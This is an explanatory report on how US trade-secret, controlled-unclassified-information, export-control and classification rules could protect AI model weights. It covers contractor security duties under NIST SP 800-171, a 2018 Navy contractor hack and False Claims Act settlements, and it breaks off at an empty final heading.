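# Controlled Unclassified and Export-Control Designations as Protection for AI Model Weights

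## What lies between public information and classified secrets?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on suitable hardware, with or without the developer's permission. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the file private and let customers use the model only through a website or programming interface. These closed-weight models are the ones a government might want to keep out of a rival's hands.

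The most restrictive legal tool for protecting model weights is classification, which limits access to people who hold a security clearance. The two main less restrictive tools in American law are the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) program, which governs how federal agencies and their contractors handle sensitive unclassified material, and export control, under which the Commerce Department decides what technology may go abroad and to whom. In January 2025, Commerce created an export control entry for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the entry, put controls on two named models by letter in June 2026, and removed the entry in November 2026. Legal protections of this sort, stronger than ordinary business secrecy and weaker than classification, can be called the intermediate tier.

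### Why the weights file is worth guarding

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the January 2025 entry, describes how weights are produced. A developer first designs the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and writes it as computer code. At this point the outputs are largely meaningless. Training then feeds large quantities of data through the model while an optimization algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights, which make the results of some operations count for more than others, and the outputs gradually improve.

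A model's architecture and supporting code are often already public or can be reverse engineered. BIS singled out the weights as valuable intellectual property because it reasoned that reverse engineering the architecture and code may be much easier than training a new set of weights. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips, and leading developers increase the scale several-fold each year. The trained weights can then be copied onto an inexpensive portable drive, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each fill about one terabyte.

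A stolen copy of a model's weights is worth less than the developer spent to create the model. The thief still needs hardware to run it and does not get the training data, the staff or the next version, so the copy loses value as newer models appear. But the developer cannot take the copy back, and it cannot monitor or cut off someone who has the file, as it can a customer who uses the model through an interface. That person may also train the model further to remove any refusals the developer built in.

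A developer cannot keep model weights locked away, because the computers that serve customers need copies of them. BIS accepted that American developers may have to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service. It also held that exporting an advanced model to any destination raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls.

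### Storage, recipients and penalties

People who talk about "protecting" weights may mean any of three kinds of rule. Some rules govern how the holder stores the information, for example by requiring encryption, access logs or locked rooms. Others govern who may receive it, which can depend on a person's nationality, clearance or reason for asking. The third kind penalizes taking the information or passing it on.

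Rules on storage, rules on recipients and criminal penalties address different failures. If hackers working for a foreign government copy a weights file from a company's server, security on the server might have stopped them. A rule on recipients does little, because the company never chose to share the file, and the hackers can be punished only if the police can reach them. If an engineer authorized to use the file shows it to a colleague who is in the country on a work visa, secure storage doesn't prevent the disclosure, and only a rule on recipients applies. When an engineer plans to sell the file, good storage may slow the theft and the prospect of prison may deter it. A legal regime with only one of these kinds of rule leaves the company to decide on the other protections itself.

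### Four regimes

Ordinary trade secrecy is the baseline protection, and it requires no government decision. Under federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of a closed-weight model fit this description. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes theft of a trade secret a crime, with up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court. The owner chooses its own security measures, and a careless company may lose its claim but breaks no law by being careless. It may also share the secret with anyone, in any country, unless some other law forbids it. This is adequate for protecting the company, but a state with its own reasons to keep a model at home gets only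 as much protection as the company chooses to provide.

The program's regulation, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), defines CUI as unclassified information that the US government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. The CUI label does not give an agency new power to restrict information. That power must come from a separate authority, and an agency head's general discretion does not count. If the authority does not specify how to handle the information, it is CUI Basic, and a uniform set of controls applies. If the authority sets its own controls, the information is CUI Specified. Information that a company creates for itself and keeps on its own systems falls outside the definition, which limits which model weights could qualify.

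The regulation binds federal agencies directly, but it applies to contractors, universities and state governments only through an agreement with an agency, such as a contract, grant or license. If an agency has to share CUI and cannot get an agreement, it can only tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protection. The usual standard for CUI stored on a contractor's own computers is NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Access must serve a lawful government purpose, but recipients do not have to pass a background investigation. Nationality matters only if the underlying law restricts access by nationality, or if the agency that designated the information adds an approved limit on sharing, such as one that excludes foreign nationals.

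CUI protection is weakest in its penalties. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that runs the program, repeated in its *Executive Agent Guidance for Implementation of the Controlled Unclassified Information Program* (2026) that sanctions for misuse depend on the law behind the particular kind of CUI. If that law has no sanctions, an agency has only the discipline it can already impose on its own staff or write into a contract. The label also does not settle requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which the agency must decide based on what the document contains.

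Export controls apply to an item regardless of who owns it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere, apart from the exclusions listed in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. One exclusion is for published information and software, so publishing an item can remove it from the EAR's scope. Not every export of an item subject to the EAR needs a license. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an export control classification number (ECCN). The ECCN for model weights was 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. Whether a listed item needs a license depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. Unlisted items are designated EAR99 and usually need no license. BIS can also require a license for a specific item or transaction by sending a single company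 what exporters call an is-informed letter.

The EAR also apply when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. They treat this release, called a deemed export, as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Letting someone inspect the material, or talking about it, counts as release if this reveals the controlled technology, even if no file is handed over. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States or to certain protected individuals such as refugees, as the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes. It also excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, so whether it covers foreign staff's access to a laboratory's weights could depend on whether the weights count as technology or as software.

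Export controls mostly restrict who may receive an item. They forbid a company to send or show a controlled item to the wrong person, but the parts of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that define an export set no general security standard for the company's servers. They do give companies a reason to encrypt, because sending or storing unclassified technology or software does not count as an export if the company encrypts it end to end, uses cryptography that meets federal standards or is at least as effective, and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

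Classification applies all three kinds of rule in their strictest form. The government classifies information under an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526 of 2009, or under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the order, an official with the authority to classify must find that disclosure could be expected to damage national security, and the information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment they exist, whoever produced them. To see classified information, a person needs a work-related reason (a "need to know") and a security clearance, which is a government finding, after a background investigation, that the person may have access. Clearances go almost only to US citizens. The information must stay in approved facilities and on approved networks. A company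 that wanted its weights classified would therefore have to rebuild its workplace and remove many of its staff from the work. Avoiding that expense is much of the appeal of an intermediate tier.

| Regime | Who designates | Whom it binds | Trigger | Security it demands | Does nationality matter? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | The owner, by keeping the information secret | Anyone who takes, discloses or uses the secret without right | Economic value from secrecy, and reasonable measures to keep it | Whatever reasonable measures the owner chooses | No | Damages; up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government |
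| CUI | A federal agency, within categories that the National Archives approves | Agencies directly; others through an agreement | Government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect | Controlled spaces; usually NIST SP 800-171 on contractors' systems | Only through the underlying law or an approved limit on sharing | Whatever the underlying law or the contract provides |
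| Export control (EAR) | BIS, by list entry or by letter | Anyone who exports, reexports or releases the item | A listed or named item going to a destination, person or use that needs a license | No general standard; encryption takes some transfers and storage outside the definition of export | Yes, even inside the United States | Civil fines; up to 20 years in prison and $1 million for a willful violation |
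| Classification | An official with classification authority, or the Atomic Energy Act itself | Cleared staff and contractors; criminal law reaches others too | Expected damage to national security, or nuclear weapons data | Approved facilities, containers and networks | Yes; clearances go almost only to citizens | Loss of clearance; prison, with the longest terms for passing secrets to a foreign government |

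### How CUI replaced "For Official Use Only"

Before 2010, each agency had its own labels for papers that were sensitive but not classified, such as "For Official Use Only" and "Sensitive But Unclassified". The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) put the total across the executive branch at more than 100. Agencies marked and guarded these documents inconsistently, and often hid the policies behind the labels from the public. In *Executive Order 13556*, Obama (2010) called this an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" that got in the way of legitimate sharing. The order replaced it with "Controlled Unclassified Information", a term already used in a May 2008 presidential memorandum, which the order rescinded.

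The order gave every agency 180 days to list the labels it was using and to propose categories, each with its basis in law, regulation or government-wide policy. The National Archives would approve the categories and publish them in a public registry, and agencies could use no others. Agencies were not to designate information as CUI if there was significant doubt about whether it qualified. The order was thus at least as much an attempt to stop agencies from restricting too much information as to protect what they held. *A New Policy on Controlled Unclassified Info* (Aftergood, 2010), written for the Federation of American Scientists on the day Obama signed the order, described CUI as information restricted because of personal privacy, proprietary data, law enforcement or certain other reasons "besides national security".

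The detailed regulation came only in September 2016. It voided the old markings, so a "For Official Use Only" stamp no longer protects a page, though the page's contents may still qualify as CUI. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reported on a Defense Department audit that found some staff still using the old markings about 13 years after the order, apparently because nobody had updated the templates. UCOR, an Energy Department contractor, set 1 September 2026 as its date for moving from the department's "Official Use Only" rules to CUI.

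The program's purpose has also changed. Since the start of 2026, ISOO has issued its guidance on classified information and CUI in a single series, on the ground that both have national security implications. This differs from Aftergood's description and makes the program seem a better fit for something like model weights than it did in 2010.

The CUI rules have not become much easier for outsiders to follow. The duties have fallen mainly on defense contractors, but in June 2026 the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed a common framework that would extend those duties to civilian agencies' contractors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). Agencies are supposed to tell contractors which information in a contract is CUI, but contractors often find it hard to work out, according to Mondaq's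 legal commentary *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance*. A September 2026 ISOO notice requires agencies to identify the CUI they hand over under each contract and to give the contractor a process for recognizing CUI in what it develops itself.

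## When do model weights count as controlled unclassified information?

Under the program's definition, weights count as CUI only if they have a link to the federal government and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect them. The regulation, part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, does not mention AI models, so the answers below for particular cases are interpretations of the legal texts, not agency rulings.

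### The link to the government

Under the regulation published on eCFR, information that a company keeps on its own systems can be controlled unclassified information only if it came from an agency or someone created or held it for one. For a copy of model weights, this test depends on who made the copy, who holds it, and for whom, not on how much harm the model could do in the wrong hands.

A company acts "on behalf of" an agency only when it runs a computer system, or keeps or collects information, to process, store or transmit federal information, and this work is more than incidental to the product or service it sells. Having the agency as a customer is not enough. A cloud provider that stores an agency's records meets this definition, but a manufacturer that receives a few federal drawings to build a radar does not. The drawings may still be CUI because they came from the agency.

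Model weights probably aren't disqualified as controlled unclassified information just because people can't read them. The regulation's definition of a document includes electronic files and "data compilations from which information can be obtained", which seems broad enough to cover a file that only a computer can use.

### A law that calls for protection

The legal authority can be permissive, such as a statute under which an agency "may" release something. But an agency cannot rely on the Freedom of Information Act, even though the Act's exemption for trade secrets is probably the best-known protection for company secrets in government files. It needs another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorization.

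The law must also correspond to one of the approved categories in the CUI Registry. In March 2026, the National Archives' online list had no category for AI models or weights. According to the change log in the National Archives' *CUI Registry*, the last new category, for operations security, dates from April 2020, and as of June 2026 the last substantive change was in September 2022.

An agency can propose a new category of controlled unclassified information (CUI), but a law must support it, according to the General Services Administration's staff guide (GSA, 2024). Until the CUI registry has a category for models, weights can be CUI only if they fit an existing one.

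Four existing CUI categories come closest to covering model weights. The table is based on the National Archives' *CUI Category* page on controlled technical information, its pages on proprietary business information and export controlled research, and the *Export Controlled* page in the Defense Department's version of the registry.

| Category | What it covers | Basic or Specified |
|---|---|---|
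| Export Controlled | Unclassified information about items, technology or software whose export could harm US national security or nonproliferation goals | Either, depending on the law behind it |
| Export Controlled Research | Systematic research, under an export rule on when researchers are free to publish | Basic |
| Controlled Technical Information | Technical data and software with a military or space application and limits on distribution | Specified |
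| General Proprietary Business Information | Trade secrets, product research and other company information | Either, depending on the law behind it |

The last column shows whether the handling rules are the program's uniform ones (Basic) or come from the underlying law (Specified). If that law has rules on only some points, the information is still Specified, and the uniform rules cover the rest. CUI Specified is a different level from Basic, not a higher one, according to Commerce Department training slides (2025), though people often take it to mean more sensitive. Weights in a Specified category would therefore not necessarily be better protected than weights in a Basic one.

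### Markings that limit who may receive CUI

An agency can limit access to only some of the people who have a lawful government purpose by adding one of the limited dissemination controls in the National Archives' *CUI Registry*. Several could suit weights. FED ONLY restricts information to federal employees and military personnel, FEDCON also allows contractors who need it for their contract, and DL ONLY restricts it to the people or organizations on a list the agency attaches.

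The NOFORN marking bars sharing information with foreign governments, foreign organizations and anyone who is not a US citizen. This is stricter than the deemed export rule, which lets permanent residents see controlled technology. A laboratory could therefore keep permanent residents on an export-controlled project but would have to remove them if an agency marked the weights NOFORN. If the agency wants to share with allies, it can instead use REL TO and name the countries that may receive the information.

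Only the agency that designates the information may apply these markings or approve a contractor's request to use them. The marking must serve a lawful government purpose or have a basis in law. A holder who still has significant doubt after checking the agency's policy should leave it off. An agency therefore could not properly mark every model it held NOFORN as a precaution.

### A company's own commercial model

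A company that trains a model with its own money and keeps the weights on its own servers does not hold CUI. The exclusion for private information applies even if the weights would otherwise fit a CUI category. While ECCN 4E091 was in effect, the weights of an advanced closed-weight model could be subject to export control without being CUI. The company also cannot choose to make its weights CUI, because a federal agency must make or approve the designation. Selling the government access to the model through an interface should not make the weights CUI, since the company did not create them for the government.

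The answer is less clear when the government helped with the training. If the company trained the model partly on an agency's nonpublic data, the agency could argue that it supplied some of the information in the weights. The company could reply that it received data, not weights, and made the weights for its own business. The regulation has no rule for this situation, so the outcome would depend heavily on what the two sides agreed when the agency supplied the data.

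If federal testers find weaknesses in a developer's model, their report might fall under the CUI registry's category for vulnerabilities in information systems, but that would not make the weights themselves CUI.

### The same weights in an agency's hands

Once the company delivers a copy of the weights to an agency, the government possesses that copy. General Proprietary Business Information is the natural category, because the weights of a closed-weight model are a trade secret. The DoD CUI Program's page *General Proprietary Business Information* has a warning notice for documents that may contain trade secrets exempt from public disclosure. If the weights were also on an export control list, the agency could use the Export Controlled category too.

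Only the agency's copy of the weights becomes CUI. The developer's original did not come from the government, so the same weights can be CUI on one server and ordinary company property on another. The agency has to protect its copy, and so does any contractor that agrees to store it for the agency. The developer's obligations for the original do not change, and a thief could steal the original instead.

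The question is harder if the company keeps a separate copy of the weights for the agency on servers reserved for government work. Those servers may well count as a federal information system because they process the agency's prompts and files, but that alone would not make the weights on them CUI. The company could argue that the weights are its own product and only the agency's data is federal information, while the agency could argue that the company holds this copy for the government. A contract clause would be a more reliable guide than the definition of CUI.

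This category protects the company's commercial interest, and the protection depends on secrecy. If the company publishes the weights, there is no trade secret left and the agency should lift the controls. Under the regulation, an unauthorized disclosure does not end CUI status, so if the agency's copy leaked, the agency would have to keep protecting the weights even though anyone could download them, at least until it formally decontrolled them.

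### A model trained at a national laboratory

Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories on the government's behalf. If a laboratory trains a model as part of its work for the department, it is fairly easy to show that the laboratory created the weights for the government. It is harder to show a legal basis for protecting them. The department's *CUI Categories* uses the same definition as the National Archives, so federal funding alone does not make weights controlled unclassified information.

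The answer then depends on the model's subject. A model that predicts the weather from public data and that the laboratory intends to publish probably fits no category. A model that helps design reactor components might fall under the Export Controlled category, which includes sensitive nuclear technology, or under the separate category for unclassified controlled nuclear information. The Export Controlled Research category could apply to work the laboratory is not free to publish. If an outside company brought its own model to the project, part of the result might also be that company's proprietary information.

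The laboratories also have instructions from President Trump. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of 24 November 2025, directs the Energy Secretary to build a shared platform of supercomputers, datasets and AI models, and to use federal scientific data to train foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. The platform must meet applicable classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity requirements. The Secretary had 120 days to identify a first set of data and models and to provide for tracking where each came from.

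The order gives more detail on outside collaborators. The Secretary must write standard agreements for sharing models and settle who owns and may license what a partnership produces. Outside collaborators who use the models must follow uniform cybersecurity and access rules and comply with export-control, privacy and classification law. The Secretary must also set up procedures for vetting these collaborators to "the highest standards".

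The order does not mention CUI or weights. It leaves the department to decide, for example, whether a university partner may download a model or only run it on the department's computers.

Its relationship to the CUI program is also uncertain. Under the CUI regulation, agencies may restrict the handling or sharing of unclassified information only through the program. As of June 2026, the National Archives' change log had no entry adding the Genesis order to the registry as a legal authority. If a Genesis model fits no CUI category, the department can still control who logs in to its computers, and the regulation does not override an agency head's statutory powers. It is less clear that the department could restrict the weights themselves as sensitive information. The access rules may therefore protect models that stay on the platform better than copies that leave it.

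### A model trained under a defense contract

This case fits the program best of the five. If the Defense Department pays a company to train a model that picks out targets in drone footage, the company creates the weights for the government, and the model has an obvious military application. Controlled Technical Information covers both technical data and software, and the National Archives' examples include datasets and executable code. Weights are stored like a dataset and used like software, but the category is broad enough that it may not matter which they are.

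For the category to apply, the department must also already limit access to the information or its distribution. The department marks technical documents with distribution statements B through F, which restrict the audience to groups such as government agencies, their contractors or the department itself. The category excludes information that is lawfully available to the public without restrictions. If the weights are on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items that need an export license, the Export Controlled category could apply too.

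General-purpose models are the difficult case. A model that drafts letters for a base housing office has a military customer, but it would be a stretch to say it has a military application in the sense the category intends. If the company adapted it from a model it had trained earlier at its own expense, the earlier model remains outside the program. The adapted version may still be CUI, even though most of its capabilities came from that earlier work. Some training methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter, so the agency could designate only the adapter.

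The contract should settle such points early. ISOO's September 2026 guidance requires a process for identifying CUI that contractors develop. ISOO also requires agencies to give contractors a way to challenge CUI status and to tell everyone who holds the information what they decide. Information that qualifies as CUI needs protection even if it is unmarked, so a contractor cannot treat a missing label as an exemption.

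### An open model fine-tuned on CUI

Suppose a contractor downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller dataset, maintenance records that the Defense Department has designated as Controlled Technical Information. The original weights are public and cannot be CUI. Whether the new weights are CUI depends on whether they contain the records.

A careful contractor would assume that weights trained on CUI are also CUI. Language models can memorize parts of their training data and reproduce them in response to the right prompt. The regulation covers "re-use" of CUI, which includes incorporating, restating or paraphrasing it in a new document. If a user can extract maintenance records from a model trained on them, the weights look like a compilation of those records in a form that is harder to read.

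The contrary argument is that training slightly changes billions of numbers without copying a record into any of them. CUI status applies to information, so if nobody can recover the information from the weights, there is nothing to protect. This argument is stronger for a model that learned a general skill, such as formatting a repair report, than for one that can recite part numbers. A contractor could test its model by trying to extract the records, but a failed attempt does not prove that a better one would fail. The regulation also sets no threshold for how much a model must reveal before its weights count as CUI.

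If the weights are CUI, they take their category from the training data. Fine-tuning on health records would point to the health information category, and fine-tuning on tax returns to the taxpayer information category. The CUI program would require protection for the fine-tuned copy even if the original model were weak and years out of date, but it would not require protection for a far more capable commercial model.

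In March, ISOO (2026) issued guidance on AI that prohibits agency staff from entering CUI into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments that do not meet the standards for CUI. The notice restricts what goes into a system, but it does not mention weights or explain whether a model trained on CUI becomes CUI.

The closest ISOO comes to mentioning model weights is its description of "open" AI systems, which may update their "internal parameters" in response to new information. Parameters are essentially the weights, so ISOO evidently knew that information from users can affect them. Its terms could confuse people who work on models, because by "closed" ISOO means a system that does not change after deployment unless someone modifies it. An open-weight model that an agency downloads and never updates would be closed in this sense.

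A contractor that decides to treat the weights as CUI does not need to embed a label in them. If marking each item is impractical, the regulation allows other clear notices, such as a warning screen at login.

### Did removing 4E091 remove a basis for marking weights?

Export-control entry 4E091 gave agencies a basis for marking some government-held copies of model weights as controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Export Controlled category of CUI depends on a list of laws and regulations. As of December 2025, the DoD CUI Program included on that list Supplement 1 to part 774 of the Export Administration Regulations, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (1996), which contained the entry for 4E091. An agency that held covered weights could therefore cite that entry as its reason for marking them, arguably even while Commerce was declining to enforce it, because the text was still in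 the regulation.

The registry cites the supplement as a whole, so it did not have to change when the entry was created or removed. Agencies should lift CUI controls as soon as practicable once information no longer needs them, so an agency that had marked weights solely because of 4E091 would have to lift the controls or find another basis for them. Lifting the controls would not give anyone permission to publish the weights.

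Model weights can still qualify on other grounds. A copy of a company's closed-weight model can be proprietary business information, and a military model can be Controlled Technical Information or appear on the Munitions List. An agency might also argue that advanced weights still match the general description of the Export Controlled category, which includes dual-use items whose export could harm national security. This argument seems weak, because a registry description does not replace a law that requires or permits protection.

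It is less clear whether the weights of the two models that Commerce controlled by letter in June 2026 count as controlled unclassified information. An is-informed letter creates a license requirement without adding anything to the Commerce Control List. Most of the provisions that allow BIS to send such letters are in part 744 of the regulations, which is not on the Defense Department's list of authorities.

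That list does include section 130 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the Defense Secretary withhold technical data with a military or space application if exporting the data requires a license. If the department held a copy of one of the two models, and the weights counted as such data, the letter might supply the missing basis. A civilian agency with the same file could not use that section. The developers' own copies were not CUI before the entry was removed, so the removal did not change their status under the CUI program.

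## What must holders of controlled unclassified information do, and do they do it?

A contractor that stores weights marked as CUI takes on its duties by contract. In defense work, most of these duties come from one clause, 252.204-7012, in the Defense Department's supplement (DFARS) to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide purchasing rules. The clause requires the contractor to meet the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171 on its own computers and to report break-ins. Any subcontractor that will handle the information must accept the same clause.

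Contractors must follow Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which dates from 2020. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, but the Defense Department had told its contracting officers earlier that month to keep using Revision 2. In July 2026 the department said it would keep enforcing Revision 2, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

### What SP 800-171 requires

Revision 2 has 110 requirements in 14 families.

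| Family | Requirements | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 22 | Give each user only the access the job needs |
| Awareness and training | 3 | Teach staff to recognize signs of an insider threat |
| Audit and accountability | 9 | Keep logs that trace each action to one user |
| Configuration management | 9 | Control changes to systems and the software they may run |
| Identification and authentication | 11 | Use multifactor authentication |
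| Incident response | 3 | Prepare for incidents and test the plan |
| Maintenance | 6 | Supervise repair staff who lack authorized access |
| Media protection | 9 | Control removable drives and wipe them before disposal |
| Personnel security | 2 | Screen people before giving them access |
| Physical protection | 6 | Escort visitors and log entry to the premises |
| Risk assessment | 3 | Scan for known vulnerabilities and fix them |
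| Security assessment | 4 | Write and update a system security plan |
| System and communications protection | 16 | Block network traffic unless a rule allows it |
| System and information integrity | 7 | Install security fixes and monitor traffic for attacks |

These requirements apply to every part of a contractor's system that stores, processes or transmits CUI, and to the equipment that protects those parts. For model weights, this includes the servers that run the model, because they load the file. A contractor therefore cannot comply by securing only the master copy and running the model on an ordinary cluster. If it stores the file with an outside cloud service, the defense clause requires the service to meet security standards equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud providers.

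The contractor must encrypt CUI when it crosses a network, unless physical safeguards protect the connection, and must protect its confidentiality in storage. Any encryption the contractor uses to do this, however strong, must run on software or hardware that has passed testing under a federal standard, FIPS 140. The contractor does not have to keep data encrypted while a processor is working on it. Weights normally sit unencrypted in the memory of the chips that run the model, so the other families of requirements have to protect them there.

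Under the access rules, the contractor must list its authorized users and give each the fewest privileges the job allows. It must also divide sensitive duties among several people so that nobody can do serious harm alone. An engineer who can copy the weights, for example, should not also manage the logs. Administrators must use multifactor authentication whenever they log in, and ordinary users must use it when they log in over a network. This requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

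SP 800-171 requires logs detailed enough to investigate misuse, but the contractor decides which events to record and how long to keep the records. The contractor must also monitor outgoing traffic for signs of attack. No requirement caps how much data may leave, so the contractor decides whether to set an alarm for a file the size of a large model's weights.

The personnel screening requirements are the least demanding on the list. The contractor must screen people before giving them access to systems that hold CUI, and must protect those systems when someone leaves or changes jobs. SP 800-171 does not specify what the screening should involve. An ordinary pre-employment background check may well be enough, and the government takes no part in the screening.

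### Reporting a break-in

The defense clause requires a contractor to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. This covers incidents that affect the system holding the CUI or the information on it, even if the harm is only possible. The contractor must then preserve images of the affected computers for at least 90 days, in case the department wants to examine them, and hand over any malicious software it isolates.

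The reporting period begins when the contractor discovers the incident, so a contractor that never notices the copying never has to report it. The clause also defines a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks. Hacking in to download a weights file clearly fits this definition, but an employee's copying the file onto a portable drive may not.

### What SP 800-172 adds

NIST wrote a second list, SP 800-172, for CUI connected with critical programs or high-value assets. Its 35 enhanced requirements are meant to counter advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded attackers, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for a long time. The requirements are recommendations unless a contractor's contract includes them. The Defense Department chose 24 of the 35 for its most sensitive unclassified work, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026),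 a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

The 24 requirements include a security operations center that works around the clock, a response team that can deploy within 24 hours, regular searches for intruders who have got past the defenses, and a penetration test at least once a year. Only devices the organization owns or issues may connect to the system.

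Two of the 11 requirements that the department left out would matter for weights. These are dual authorization, under which two people must approve a critical operation, and enhanced screening of staff, repeated at intervals. The department did keep a related requirement to protect systems if adverse information emerges about someone with access.

### Contracts with civilian agencies

Outside defense, no equivalent clause applies across the government. The general FAR clause for contractors' systems has only 15 basic requirements. It protects federal contract information, a broader and less sensitive class of material that the government does not intend to release.

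In January 2025 the FAR Council proposed a standard CUI clause for all agencies. It would have required contractors to follow Revision 2 of SP 800-171 and to report incidents within eight hours of discovering them. That version did not become final, and in June 2026 the council proposed the revised framework that Mayer Brown described. The duties of a civilian contractor that holds a copy of a laboratory's weights for an agency therefore still depend on its own contract.

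### A theft, and the audit that followed

The Defense Department gave its contractors until the end of 2017 to implement SP 800-171 but did not routinely check whether they had. By bidding for a contract, a company represented that it would comply.

In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers broke into the network of a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, a Navy research organization based in Rhode Island, according to *China hacked a Navy contractor and secured a trove of highly sensitive data on submarine warfare* (Nakashima and Sonne, Washington Post, June 2018). They took 614 gigabytes of material, including plans for a submarine-launched supersonic anti-ship missile that was part of a project called Sea Dragon, sensor data, and information about submarine radio rooms and their cryptographic systems. The material was on the contractor's unclassified network,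 but officials told the reporters that it could be considered classified when combined.

The attackers removed about as much data from the contractor's unclassified network as a large model's weights file contains. Officials did not name the contractor or say which safeguards had failed, so it is unclear whether the company had ignored SP 800-171 or the hackers had got past the controls the standard requires.

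After the Post's report, the department's inspector general said that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had asked for a review of contractors' cybersecurity. The resulting *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* (2019) examined a small group of contractors and found that they did not apply the SP 800-171 requirements consistently. The failures were mostly basic. Contractors did not always use multifactor authentication or strong passwords, fix known vulnerabilities, protect CUI on removable drives, or limit access according to people's duties. Contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before giving it a contract, and some had not told contractors which information was CUI.

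The auditors did not draw a random sample, so their findings don't give a failure rate for all contractors. A later special report by the inspector general, *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor Networks* (2023), suggests that the same problems were widespread and persistent. It drew on five audits from 2018 to 2023 and five fraud investigations that the office had supported since 2022, and again found missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords and unfixed vulnerabilities. The fraud cases involved contractors already under suspicion, so they too probably make the average contractor look worse than it is.

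### Contractors' own scores

Since November 2020, the Defense Department has required contractors subject to SP 800-171 to score themselves and post the result in a government database before they win a contract. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is minus 203. Government assessors at the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the Defense Contract Management Agency, can also review a contractor's paperwork or examine its systems and assign their own score.

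The best-documented gap between a company's own score and an outsider's comes from a fraud case. MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated a score of minus 142. According to the Justice Department, MORSE did not correct the score in the database until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena.

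One company's score shows how far wrong a self-assessment can be without anyone in the government noticing, though it is little evidence of how common such errors are. Apart from a few selected reviews, the department had only the score the company reported.

### Settlements over false security claims

The Justice Department has tried to deter such errors with the False Claims Act, which makes a company liable for up to three times the government's loss if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A company that bills the government while misrepresenting its security can be liable under the Act. Employees who know about the problem can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. In October 2021 the department started a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to bring such cases.

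MORSE settled for $4.6 million and the Georgia Tech Research Corporation for $875,000, according to *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems. Hive Systems notes that liability came from the false certification, whether or not anyone had broken in. The government had accused Georgia Tech of failing to run antivirus software in a laboratory that did cyber-defense research for the military, and of reporting a score of 98 for an environment that did not exist. Before the settlement, Georgia Tech replied that the work involved no protected information and that the government had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions. A similar dispute could easily arise over model weights, because it can be hard to tell whether a particular model is CUI.

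On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced the largest and most recent of the three settlements, under which ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which make aerospace and defense equipment, would pay $13 million. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the allegations concern work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA between January 2018 and October 2024. For long stretches of that period the companies allegedly had no proper system security plan, the document that describes a system and how it meets each requirement. They allegedly left out some controls, failed to carry out plans for correcting the gaps, and submitted inaccurate assessments. From February 2023 they also allegedly kept engineering and manufacturing documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the FedRAMP Moderate standard.

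The government did not identify a specific cyberattack or breach in the ILC case. These cases were also settled, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true. The alleged conduct went on for almost seven years before the companies paid, which makes the Act a slow way to protect a file that someone could copy in a day. The Act does give executives a reason to check a score carefully before they sign it.

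### Certification by outsiders

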